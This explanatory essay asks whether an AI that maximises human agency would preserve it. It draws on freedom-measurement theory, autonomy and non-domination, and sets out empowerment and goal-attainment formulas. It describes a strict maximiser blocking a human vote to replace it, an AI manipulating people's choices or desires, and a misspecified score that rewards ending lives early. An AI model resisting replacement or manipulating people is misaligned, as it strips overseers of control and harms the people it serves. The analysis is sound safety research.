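*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that a superintelligence makes human decisions no more unnecessary than the laws of physics do. The argument does not depend on limiting what the AI knows or does. Physics governs every movement of Anna's hand when she writes a letter, and we still say that Anna wrote it. To have agency, she must influence her actions, but she need not be the only influence on them. She does not lose her agency just because something else foresees her actions or carries them out for her. This is a version of compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do.

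*Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, a post by the same author from a year earlier, makes the same case. It compares a superintelligence that simulates a person to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Even if somebody then deletes the original code, its meaning still determines what the machine does. The post also describes a superintelligence that shows someone a formal proof of what they will do next. They can do something else, which makes the proof wrong.

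A commenter replied that a superintelligence would have no reason to show anyone the proof. It could start from the choice it wanted, work out which words would produce it, and say them. Another commenter compared this to boiling a kettle. A person who puts a kettle on a lit stove controls whether it boils, even though they don't direct each exchange of heat in the water. In the same way, an AI that picks Anna's circumstances to get a particular choice from her controls that choice, even though it leaves the last step to her brain.

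The comparison with physics also fails here. Gravity does not change when Anna changes her plans, so if she builds a longer ladder, she gets higher. But the top-up AI changes its gift to cancel out whatever she does. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* more carefully claims that a superintelligence could have non-coercion among its aims and could then leave weaker minds as free as physics leaves them. That seems right, but people's freedom would then depend on the superintelligence's aims, and the comparison with physics gives no reason to expect non-coercion to be one of them.

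The earlier post answers the manipulation objection by arguing that if an AI overpowers Anna's will, Anna is no longer present, so the AI has replaced her with something else and has not made *her* decision. A commenter asked how this applies to someone who parrots a cult leader, since the choice to obey still seems to be theirs, and they could become themselves again by choosing differently. The post's answer also makes the claim true by definition, because any decision that the AI controls stops counting as Anna's. Anna needs a way to tell which decisions are still hers, and this definition doesn't give her one.

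### Decisions in imagined lives

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* proposes a test that starts from computer programs. A program's code determines what it will do, and a machine that alters the steps is running a different program. People are less stable, because different events can turn the same person into very different people. The paper therefore considers all the life stories a person could have lived, at any level of detail. The whole collection depends only on the person, although how each story turns out depends on the events in it.

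The next step is to exclude the histories in which something rewrites the person's brain. The remaining histories might contain no superintelligence and no highly skilled swindlers, or might give the person mild and harmless aids to thinking. The person's decisions in these histories, taken together, are the standard for which decisions are legitimately theirs.

Suppose Anna has to decide whether to emigrate. In one history she first spends a year abroad, and in another she talks it over with her sister. In a third, an AI stimulates her brain until she longs to leave, so that history doesn't count. If she goes in nearly all the histories that do count, going is her legitimate decision. A superintelligence cannot help her reach it unless she asks for help within those histories, because its influence would otherwise disqualify them. On this account, people remain necessary for working out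 what they would decide. By the test in the table, Anna has some control, because if she had been inclined to decide differently, an AI that followed her histories would have acted differently.

The answer now depends largely on which histories are legitimate. Brain surgery is an easy case, but a commenter on the earlier post gave a harder one: to help someone find a spouse, a superintelligence makes another person's driverless car bump into theirs when both are looking for a partner and in the right mood to meet one. The commenter considered this help, like a friend seating two guests together at dinner. Other people would call it manipulation, and a ban on rewriting brains doesn't settle who is right.

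The author admits that legitimacy is open to interpretation, as are the options within the histories and the way to combine their results. The proposal is to leave these questions mostly to the person inside the histories, which should lead to a "fixpoint", a set of histories that supports itself. One way to write this is to let $H$ be a set of histories and $J(H)$ the set that Anna would accept as legitimate after living through those in $H$. The condition is then

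$$J(H) = H.$$

More than one set of histories may satisfy it. Suppose Anna lives inside a strict sect in some histories and outside it in others. In each case, she might accept only the histories that share her situation. Each set would then support itself, and the two could give opposite answers about emigrating. Somebody has to choose a starting point, and that choice is a moral judgment about how people should come to their views. The claim is only that the histories are a firmer standard than whatever Anna might ask for when facing a superintelligence directly. That is plausible for gross manipulation.

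Suppose the real Anna stays, although nearly all the imagined ones leave. If the AI follows the histories and moves her abroad, her actual choice makes no more difference than her work did under the top-up. If it follows her choice instead, it uses the histories only as a warning that something may have interfered with her. They seem more useful, and much less dangerous, when used this way.

The first commenter on the 2025 post worried that people who defer to an AI may never learn to decide well, and that some of what free will needs, such as control over short-term urges, may itself be a skill. The author replied that the post was answering a different claim, that people naturally become unnecessary in a superintelligent world. But the imagined histories could make the problem worse, because many of the Annas in them live without a superintelligence and get decades of practice at making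 decisions, while the real Anna relies on an AI even for choices like what to have for lunch. Over time, the AI would be following the decisions of people with skills the real Anna never developed.

The author also conceded that most readers may find the proposal "too unapologetically transhumanist", because under it humanity might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination. The earlier post defends this by arguing that proteins and synapses are already clumsy simulators of a person, so a better simulator would lose nothing essential. A commenter replied that he is present in the structure of those proteins and synapses. People could also decide within the histories to keep a physical form, and an AI that followed the histories would then have to provide one.

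The AI may predict Anna's decision wrongly if the histories it imagines are sketchy. But if they are detailed enough to be reliable, the women in them may be conscious, in which case the AI will have put some of them through miserable years abroad to find out whether the real Anna should go.

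## What would have to be counted as agency?

An AI that maximises agency needs a way to tell which of two situations gives a person more of it. Economists and philosophers have worked for decades on a closely related problem, how to measure freedom, without agreeing on an answer. Côté (2021) argues in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that people who disagree about how to measure freedom disagree about what freedom is, whereas economists who disagree about how to measure inflation agree on what it is and differ only over how to average the prices of different goods.

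A case in Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) shows how much people can disagree about what counts as agency. Jill, a new graduate, becomes a teacher in every version of the case. In the first, society has already removed most other jobs, including the civil engineering she preferred, because it considers them unsuitable for women. In another, her village presses her to adopt a local chieftain's preferences. In a third, an official makes the choice for her. A list of the jobs open to Jill would reveal the problem only in the first version.

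### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options a person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to it. They compared menus, meaning sets of options from which a person can pick one. They did not assume that every two menus are comparable, only that the comparisons are consistent: if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The axioms are:

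- **No choice:** All menus with a single option offer equal freedom, whatever the option is.
- **Some choice:** A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence:** Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they compare.

Only one ranking satisfies all three. Menu $A$ offers at least as much freedom as menu $B$ exactly when it has at least as many options:

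$$A \succeq B \iff |A| \ge |B|.$$

An example with four jobs shows how the proof works. By the no-choice axiom, a menu with only teaching ties with a menu with only nursing. If we add engineering to both, they still tie by independence, so {teaching, engineering} ties with {nursing, engineering}. Engineering alone also ties with farming alone, so adding nursing to both gives a tie between {nursing, engineering} and {nursing, farming}. Therefore {teaching, engineering} ties with {nursing, farming}, although the two menus have no job in common. Swapping options one at a time like this shows that any two menus of the same size tie.

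Larger menus must also rank above smaller ones. By the some-choice axiom, {teaching, engineering} ranks above {teaching}. Adding nursing to both menus keeps their order, so {teaching, engineering, nursing} ranks above {teaching, nursing}. All menus of two rank equally, so every menu of three ranks above every menu of two. The same reasoning puts menus of four above menus of three, and so on.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle", so their theorem is perhaps a reason to doubt one of the axioms. Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one. If we require only that a second option not reduce freedom, the only new possibility is a ranking in which all menus tie. If independence covers adding options but not removing them, we also get counts with a ceiling, where for example a tenth option adds nothing to the first nine. None of these rankings depends on what the options are.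 Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is mainly responsible for the result.

Sen's best-known objection is to this feature. In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, his reply in the same issue of the journal, he compared a menu of three good options with a menu of three terrible ones. If we only count options, the two menus are equal. An AI that maximised the count would even replace three careers that Jill would love with four that she would hate.

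One could accept the count and say that Jill is freer but worse off. Côté takes a similar view, in which the quality of people's options affects the value of their freedom but not the amount. That may be the right way to use the word "freedom", but the agency maximiser would still be increasing people's freedom while destroying much of its value.

Near-duplicate options are a problem for another axiom, independence. Suppose one commuter can get to work only by train, and another only in a blue car. Neither has any choice, so we might agree that they tie. If each is also given a red car, independence implies that they still tie, although one can now choose between a train and a car, and the other only between two colours of car. This argument uses only the half of the axiom about adding options, which Foster considers beyond dispute. Empowerment, the measure from robotics, avoids the problem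 by ignoring differences between actions that lead to the same result, but somebody still has to decide which results count as the same.

### Judging options by value and variety

Standard economics values a set of options by the best option in it. By this measure, three good options beat three terrible ones, and a second car of a different colour adds little. However, Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that a person would also lose nothing by this measure if every option except the best one disappeared. He uses fasting as a counterexample. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. If the food runs out, the person who was fasting loses the option of eating and so can no longer fast, even though he eats no less than before.

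This matters more if an AI can predict choices. Foster asks why unchosen options would have any value if a person's preferences were fixed and known. If they had none, an AI that knew Jill would pick engineering could remove every other job without lowering the score of her options.

One answer is that Jill may not know her preferences yet. Foster considers several preferences she might turn out to have, and ranks one menu at least as high as another only if, under every one of those preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best option. If Jill might come to prefer either teaching or engineering, a menu with both jobs ranks above a menu with just one.

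The result depends on which preferences we include. If we include only one, we are again scoring each menu by its best option. If we include every possible preference, one menu ranks above another only when it contains all of the other's options and more, so we cannot rank most menus against each other. Kenneth Arrow made the remaining menus comparable by giving each preference a probability and averaging over them, but if every possible preference is equally likely, his method can reduce to counting again. An AI that knows nothing about what people want can therefore do little more than count options. To improve on a count, it has to treat some preferences as more likely or more important than others. Goal-attainment power covers many possible goals, so we likewise have to choose which goals to include.

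A measure of freedom that combines the quantity and quality of options can reverse its ranking of two people when both gain the same option. In an example from Foster, the quality of a menu is the number of options in the world that its best option equals or beats, and the menu's score is the average of its quality and its size. Menu A has three options and a quality of 7, so it scores 5. Menu B has four options and a quality of 5, so it scores 4.5. If the same new option, with a quality of 8, is added to both menus, A scores 6 and B scores 6.5. An AI that used this average would rate the person with menu A as freer before the addition and the person with menu B as freer after it.

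Other economists have tried to measure variety. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert, for example, proposed comparing menus by how dissimilar their options are and the range they cover. The train and the red car would then offer more than the two cars. But a range depends only on the extremes. If someone may work either no hours a week or sixty, letting them work thirty does not extend the range, even though thirty may be what they want. Terrible options can also be very varied. Drowning, hanging and poison differ more from one another than three pleasant flats in the same street do.

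Whether two options are similar also depends on who is choosing. To an atheist, a Catholic church and a Lutheran one may seem nearly the same, but people have fought wars over the difference. An AI that measured variety would have to know which differences matter to people, which requires knowing a good deal about what they value. Sen argues that we cannot judge how much freedom people have without considering what they value and have reason to value. If he is right, an AI cannot measure agency first and leave the question of values for later, which the agency proposal had seemed to allow.

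Even so, an AI should also keep some options that people do not value now. Côté argues that freedom is valuable partly because people learn from it and improve their preferences. Jill may have to try engineering to learn that she dislikes it, and if the AI has removed every other job by then, she cannot act on what she has learned.

### Capabilities

Sen proposes looking at what people are able to do and be. He calls achievements such as being well nourished or moving about "functionings", and defines a person's capability as the set of combinations of functionings they could achieve. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one is disabled, they do not have the same capability to get around.

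Income can mislead in the same way. Sen's figures for 1984 give South Africa an income of \$2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, compared with \$360 and 70 years for Sri Lanka. Life expectancy measures an achievement, not a freedom, but nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to, so it is some evidence of what people were able to do. Contentment is no better a guide than income. A disabled person may be resigned to their situation and take pleasure in small things, yet still be unable to go out. For the same reason, people's satisfaction with a superintelligence could be a misleading measure of their agency.

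The approach needs a way to weigh capabilities against each other. Sen calls this problem "inescapably evaluational", meaning that no technical method can remove the value judgment. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside him, drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. Sen has resisted a fixed list because he thinks each society should decide through public discussion which capabilities matter.

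The two are closer than this suggests. *Critique of Alternatives* (Crocker, 2008) describes both as relying on discussion to decide what is valuable in itself, which Nussbaum calls "cooperative critical discourse". They differ over how much of the result a philosopher can write down in advance. A fixed list would give a superintelligence something definite to optimise, but could lock in its authors' mistakes. A list that people keep revising avoids this, but the AI would take part in the discussion, or at least shape what people read before joining it, and might steer them towards capabilities that are easy to provide.

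A person's capability set is also hard to measure in practice, because we can observe what they do but not everything else they could have done. More than three decades after Sen first set out his approach, practitioners had still not measured one, according to *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom* (Silva-Leander, 2011). A superintelligence might predict what people could have done much better than an economist, but those people would then have to trust its judgement of how free they were.

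The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected instead that Sen had an "athletic" image of people, as if their lives were valuable only so far as they actively chose most of what happened in them. Pettit (2001) discusses this objection in *Capability and Freedom*, a defence of Sen. Someone whose town drained its swamps a century ago is safe from malaria without having chosen or done anything. Sen's measure can still count this safety as a benefit, because healthy people can do more.

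### Whose aims are they?

Options and capabilities are about what people can get. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also includes the ability to decide what to aim for. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, Anna did not show any control by reaching a million dollars, because the top-up AI's guarantee had made it a foregone conclusion.

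The word "reliably" also matters. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) quotes Côté's example of two people with the same options, Regina, who nearly always does what she has decided to do, and Willy, who nearly always gives in to temptation. By standard measures, they are equally free. Côté prefers to say that an option can be available to a greater or lesser degree. For instance, if Regina would finish an evening course nine times in ten and Willy only twice in ten, we could count the course as 0.9 of an option for her and 0.2 for him.

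An AI could raise Willy's score by coaching him, by keeping temptations out of his way, or by altering his brain so that he wanted only to study. All three could produce the same score, so we need an account of autonomy to tell them apart.

In an influential 1971 account, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One drug addict may crave the drug but wish the craving did not move him, while another is glad of his craving. In Frankfurt's view, the reluctant addict is moved by a desire he does not identify with, whereas the willing addict has made the desire his own. Gerald Dworkin similarly took autonomy to be the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

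A superintelligence could get round a test based on endorsement alone. Suppose it makes a man love gambling and also makes him proud of loving it, so that he endorses his desire. We could ask whether he endorses his pride as well, but the AI could have changed that too, and it could do the same at any further level of reflection. Dworkin guarded against this by requiring people's reflection to be free of influences such as hypnosis and manipulation. His requirement rules out the gambler's endorsement, but we still have to decide which influences are manipulation. Schools and parents also shape how people judge their desires, and most of us do not think this makes everyone's desires inauthentic.

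John Christman's solution was to look at the history of a desire. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they would not reject it after considering how they came to have it. This test works well for the gambler, who might be horrified to learn what the AI had done. It works less well if the AI could tell him the whole story and persuade him to be grateful.

Philosophers with a relational view of autonomy think it depends partly on a person's dealings with others. Marina Oshana argues that someone who lives under another's control lacks autonomy even if they approve of the arrangement. This avoids the problem of manipulated endorsement, since the AI cannot make people autonomous by getting them to approve of its control. But it also means that a monk who chose obedience after long thought is not autonomous, which many monks would dispute. Andrea Westlund asks instead whether a person is ready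 to answer for their commitments when others question them. The monk can pass this test, while a follower who only repeats what the AI told him cannot. The test is not worth much unless some of the questioners have views that the AI did not give them.

Because opportunities are hard to observe, Silva-Leander suggests assessing how autonomously people make decisions instead of measuring what they could have chosen. But autonomy cannot be all there is to agency, since a prisoner may endorse all his aims and still have no way to pursue them.

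### Options held by permission

Philip Pettit argues that freedom is non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even power that is used kindly. The standard example is a slave whose master never interferes with him. The slave may have more options than many free people, but he has them only because his master is good-natured. Côté explains that if I could easily stop you doing anything I disliked, and get away with it, then whatever you do has my implicit permission.

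On this view, people who depended on a kindly superintelligence could be unfree however many options it gave them. The other measures leave this out because they are based on the options people have now. Côté proposes measuring how *robustly* people have their options by how much the world would have to change before an option disappeared. For example, two tenants might both stay in their flats for life, though one's landlord could have evicted her on a whim and the other's would have had to win a court case. Both had the option of staying, but the second tenant had it more robustly.

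It is unclear whether any agency maximiser could pass this test. It would be much more capable than any court, army or government, so if it stopped wanting people to have their options, nothing might prevent it from taking them away. Relying on it to keep wanting this looks a lot like relying on the master's good nature.

One possible reply is that engineers could limit the AI's power. They might build an AI whose objective never changes, unlike a master, who can change his mind, or one that has no means of interfering with people. An AI that really could not interfere with people would not dominate them. A fixed objective is less reassuring because, although it would protect people from changes in the AI's goals, it would subject them permanently to the judgment of whoever wrote it. The AI would also still have to interpret the objective, for example by deciding which options count as different.

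The better reply is that power does not dominate people who can effectively contest it. A government can tax and imprison its citizens, but on the republican view they may still be free if they share in controlling it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw a similar distinction for AI. They say that humanity could be permanently disempowered while remaining prosperous, but that delegating decisions is not enough to disempower people, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

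A strict maximiser would have a reason to resist being replaced. Suppose people vote to exchange it for a weaker AI, and it correctly predicts that this will lower their total agency by 10%. If the power to replace it counts for less than that in its measure, the AI will block the change. People could then overrule it only when it agreed. To pass Pettit's test, the AI would have to obey the vote even when this reduced agency by its own measure, so it would no longer be strictly maximising that measure. This fits the republican view that Love (2025) develops in *The Right to Freedom*, which starts from Kant's idea that each person has an innate right to freedom. Such a right is naturally a limit on what the AI may do, not a quantity it can trade.

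We could try to keep the maximiser by making robustness part of its score. Its own unchecked power would then lower the score, so it would have a reason to accept restraints or to fade away, like the superintelligence that Yudkowsky imagined. But if it gave up too much power, it might be unable to stop people from dominating each other.

Pettit's test might also seem too strict. The neighbours in any street could band together and take everything one household owned, and if the mere possibility is enough for domination, nobody has ever been free. A measure that allows for degrees avoids this conclusion. The neighbours would have to agree on a plan and deal with the police, so the household is fairly secure. A superintelligence might face neither obstacle. How secure people must be to count as free is another value judgment, and a commitment to maximising agency does not settle it.

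The table shows which losses would lower each score. Where the entry for capabilities is "depends", the answer depends on which capabilities we include. For endorsement, it depends on whether the manipulation also changes how people judge their own desires, and for non-domination, on whether the loss involves someone's unchecked power. An AI that maximised any one of these scores could cause several of the losses without lowering that score.

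| Loss | Number of options | Best option | Variety | Capabilities | Endorsement of desires | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible options replace the same number of good ones | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends |
| Near-copies of the favourite replace the other options | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Depends |
| Every option but the favourite disappears | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Depends |
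| Someone manipulates what a person wants | No | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| People lose their joint say over the future | No | No | No | Depends | No | Depends |
| An AI gains unchecked power over people's options but never uses it | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

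## How can human agency be written as a formula?

An AI that maximises agency has to give every possible future a number. Researchers have proposed two main measures that could supply this number. Empowerment, which comes from robotics, depends on how much a person's actions can change what happens. Goal-attainment power, which Heitzig and Potham designed for AI systems that serve people, depends on how many goals a person could reach and how reliably. Both are expressed in bits, a unit from information theory.

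### What a bit is

A bit is the information needed to tell which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Finding out how a fair coin landed gives one bit. Finding out which of eight evenly matched horses won gives three, because three yes-or-no questions are enough if each one halves the number of possible winners. In general, $k$ equally likely possibilities take $\log_2 k$ bits, the number of times we have to halve $k$ to get to 1.

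Predictable events give less information. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, its tosses give only 0.47 bits each on average, because the result is seldom a surprise. The formula behind this figure is the entropy of $X$, where each result $x$ has probability $p(x)$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

We can also ask how much one thing tells us about another. The mutual information between an action $A$ and a later state of the world $S$ is the amount by which knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the state:

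$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Here $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did.

### Empowerment

Suppose a vending machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and it always works. If a woman presses each button half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about which drink will come out. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of it, so the mutual information between button and drink is 1 bit. If she presses "tea" nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits, although she has the same control over the machine as before.

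Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure the control and leave out the habits. They therefore took the highest mutual information that any pattern of actions could produce:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Communications engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a line can carry from sender to receiver. In empowerment, the person's actions are the sender and the future is the receiver. A machine with $k$ buttons that each reliably produce a different drink gives $\log_2 k$ bits, so eight drinks give 3 bits. If all eight buttons produce tea, the machine gives 0 bits.

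Unreliable machines give less, but the amount depends on how they fail.

| What the two-button machine does | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Always delivers the chosen drink | 1 bit |
| Delivers nothing one time in ten | 0.9 bits |
| Delivers the wrong drink one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Delivers the wrong drink half the time | 0 bits |
| Always delivers the wrong drink | 1 bit |

A wrong drink lowers the score more than a missing one because nobody can tell from a cup of tea whether the machine made a mistake. In the last row, the button still completely determines the drink, so the score is as high as for a perfect machine.

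Most actions take more than one step to have their effect. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes an early test in a maze of squares, in which an agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay still. Two steps allow 25 different sequences of moves, but many of them end on the same square. On open ground, the agent can reach 13 squares in two steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.7 bits. In a dead end, it can only stay put or move one or two squares out, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.6 bits.

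Salge and colleagues explain the appeal of empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and have never compared their lives with and without one. Empowerment is meant to capture this value of being prepared. It also gives an agent a reason to avoid death, since a dead agent has zero empowerment.

### What people could do and what they actually do

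Empowerment measures potential, so the woman at the machine has one bit of it even if she has bought tea every day for twenty years. Effective empowerment is the information her actions carry about the future given how she actually behaves. Hers is zero, because both the button she presses and the drink she gets are entirely predictable.

The gap can be large even for someone who tries everything. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 possible actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose the last action half the time. If it picks all 100 equally often, its actions carry only about 0.08 bits.

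Effective empowerment is easier to estimate than the full maximum, because it doesn't require a search through every way a person might behave. According to Heitzig and Potham, the maximum is hard to compute, and researchers who train assistants have used substitutes for it. But effective empowerment makes a strange goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study a very similar quantity, realised influence-information, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They point out that maximising it requires random behaviour, whereas people who pursue a goal competently tend to avoid randomness. An AI that maximised effective empowerment would have a reason to get the tea drinker to vary her order, whether or not she likes coffee.

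### Control over things nobody wants

Neither version of empowerment includes any goals, so both count useless control. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this in their original paper. They gave the example of an agent that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash that only its own eyes detect. The ability to produce the flash adds to the agent's empowerment, whether or not it is useful.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how badly maximising empowerment could mislead an AI. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the AI has to choose between two arrangements. In the first, the person cannot reach any of the goals, but has a board of seven switches that affect nothing they care about. At each step they can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work,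 but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never reach one. That gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would choose the first arrangement because it allows more possible histories.

Claude, an AI model, drafted the paper and carried out its derivations, but this case is small enough to check by hand. The board also scores higher if we count only final states instead of histories, with 6 bits against 2.3. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

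A defender of empowerment could object that the switches are worthless by construction, while most real control is good for something. That objection is fair for money or mobility, but much weaker for a superintelligence, which could easily invent new kinds of control. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. An AI that let someone position every particle would raise their empowerment enormously.

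Empowerment can also be high when a person doesn't get what she wants, as with the vending machine that always delivers the wrong drink. A customer who notices the pattern will press the other button and get the right one. If she never notices, she never gets the drink she wants, yet her empowerment and effective empowerment are both as high as on a perfect machine. In a version from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a two-goal interface succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise visibly fails, and observers learn 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing. If somebody swaps the results, the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero, but observers still learn 0.9 bits. A measure that depends only on information therefore cannot distinguish the two interfaces.

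### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham instead start from goals, which they define as conditions the world could satisfy, such as "Jill is an engineer". The AI takes a large set of possible goals and estimates how likely the person would be to reach each one if they were trying.

Write $C(s,g)$ for a person's capability to reach goal $g$ from situation $s$. The definition works one step at a time:

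$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ already holds in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and } g \text{ does not hold,}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the last line, $s'$ is the next situation, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later success count for less. The result is a discounted chance of success. If Jill would have an 80% chance of qualifying as an engineer after exactly four years, and $\gamma$ is 0.95 per year, her capability is $0.8 \times 0.95^4$, or about 0.65.

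Her individual power combines these capabilities over every possible goal:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

If Jill can reach $k$ goals immediately and for certain, and no others, the sum is $k$ and her power is $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$, which Heitzig and Potham call the reliability preference, matters when success is uncertain. Suppose Jill can have either of two jobs for certain, while Ruth can choose between two coin tosses. One toss decides between teaching and nursing, and the other between engineering and farming. Ruth can therefore give herself a one-half chance of any of four jobs. If we added up the chances, both women's sums would be 2, giving each 1 bit of power. With $\zeta = 2$, Jill still has 1 bit, but Ruth's sum is $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, so she has 0 bits.

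On the switchboard, every capability is zero, so the useless switches add nothing. The swapped vending machine also scores badly, as long as the AI's model of the customer reflects that she doesn't know about the swap. Both results are big improvements on empowerment.

### Which parts the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham listed requirements for a measure of power and proved that most of the formula for $I$ follows from them.

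| Requirement | What it means | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality, monotonicity and independence | It doesn't matter which goal has which chance. Any better chance raises power. A goal with the same chance in two situations doesn't affect how they compare. | Power depends on a sum with one term for each goal |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing | Such a goal contributes zero |
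| Reliability preference | Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Each term grows faster as the chance grows |
| Delay invariance | Shrinking every chance by the same factor doesn't change which situation ranks higher | Each term is a power of the chance, with $\zeta$ above 1 |
| Additivity | Power in two unrelated areas of life adds up | The logarithm |

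Suppose Jill chooses a job and, separately, a town. Her chance of getting both the job and the town she wants is the product of the two chances, so the sum over all combinations is the sum for jobs multiplied by the sum for towns. The last step, taking the logarithm, turns this multiplication into addition. If Jill is certain to get whichever of four jobs and eight towns she chooses, she has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, with 2 from the jobs and 3 from the towns.

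The axioms for capability are less restrictive. They require, for example, that a goal score zero only when the person has no chance of reaching it, and that better prospects give a higher score. Many formulas satisfy them, and Heitzig and Potham describe using the discounted chance as a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest one.

The axioms also leave the value of $\zeta$ open. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 for symmetry, since only that value makes the scores for complete control and pure chance equally far from zero. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Someone who can bring about any of them for certain has 2 bits, and someone who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0. If all four are equally likely whatever the person does, the score with $\zeta = 2$ is $-2$ bits, which we could read as chance having all the power that the person would otherwise have.

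That is neat mathematics, but it is a weak reason for a superintelligence to run people's lives by the formula. Ruth, with her choice of coin tosses, scores 0 bits. So does a graduate whom an official assigns to farming regardless of what she wants. If Ruth's chances slipped to 0.49 for each job, she would score slightly below the graduate with no choice at all, and an AI that followed the formula would rather assign her a job than let her choose. With $\zeta = 1.1$, her original coin tosses would score 0.9 bits, far more than the other graduate's 0. None of the axioms determines how unreliable a person's options must be to be worse than no choice, which depends on what matters to people.

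The most disputable axiom is neutrality, because it treats all goals alike. If a person can reach every goal on the list for certain, the score depends only on how many there are, so the formula has the same fault as counting options. For example, four careers that Jill would hate score 2 bits, while three that she would love score only 1.6.

### Power over time and under risk

A person's power changes over a lifetime, and an AI can never be sure how. Heitzig and Potham therefore need a score for the whole uncertain future. With several people, they first combine everyone's power at each moment, but for one person the formula can start from individual power:

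$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta I(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

For each moment $u$ from now ($t$) onward, the formula turns the power $I$ into a penalty, $2^{-\eta I}$. With $\eta = 1$, the penalty is 1 for 0 bits of power, 1/2 for 1 bit, and 1/4 for 2 bits. The AI adds up the penalties, using its own discount factor $\gamma_r$ to give later moments less weight, and averages over what might happen. Because of the minus sign in front, smaller penalties give a higher score.

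Suppose a person lives through two moments, and ignore the AI's discount factor. If they have 2 bits of power at both, the penalties add up to 1/2 and the score is 1 bit. If they have 4 bits at first and none later, the penalties are 1/16 and 1, and the score is about $-0.1$ bits. Both lives have 4 bits of power in total, but the steady one scores higher. Risk lowers the score in a similar way. With $\rho = 1$ and a single moment, a guaranteed 2 bits scores 2, while an even chance of 4 bits or none scores about 0.9.

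Heitzig and Potham chose steadiness and caution because they wanted an AI to behave that way, but the axioms also allow other formulas. For time, a formula can add up discounted power, favour an uneven life or favour a steady one. For risk, it can average, favour uncertainty or penalise it. Many people would want steadiness and caution in old age, when a sudden loss of power is frightening. But someone happy to spend ten poor years as a student for a brilliant career later would have to persuade the AI to let them.

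The score also depends on how the AI's model represents endings. Every moment adds a penalty, so a shorter future can score higher than a longer one. With 2 bits at each moment, one moment scores 2 bits and two moments score 1 bit. If the model stopped counting moments when a person died, the AI could raise its score by ending their life early. The remedy is to keep counting moments after death, with the person's power at zero. One moment with 2 bits followed by death then scores about $-0.3$. Heitzig and Potham do this in one of their examples for a robot that somebody destroys. An engineer would have to do the same for people, and getting it wrong would be catastrophic.

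### A menu for someone who makes mistakes

The two measures give very different advice about how many options to offer. Suppose a person has to choose one of $k$ dishes, wants one particular dish, and sometimes picks another by mistake. Heitzig and Potham use a standard model of errors in which the person is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the dish they want as any given other dish. The number $\beta$ measures how rational they are. If $\beta = 2$, the ratio is about 7.4, and the chance of picking the right dish is

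$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + k - 1}.$$

Each extra dish adds a goal the person could reach, but also another chance to make a mistake. The table uses $\zeta = 2$ and leaves out discounting, which would lower every goal-attainment figure by the same amount.

| Dishes | Chance of getting the dish they want | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
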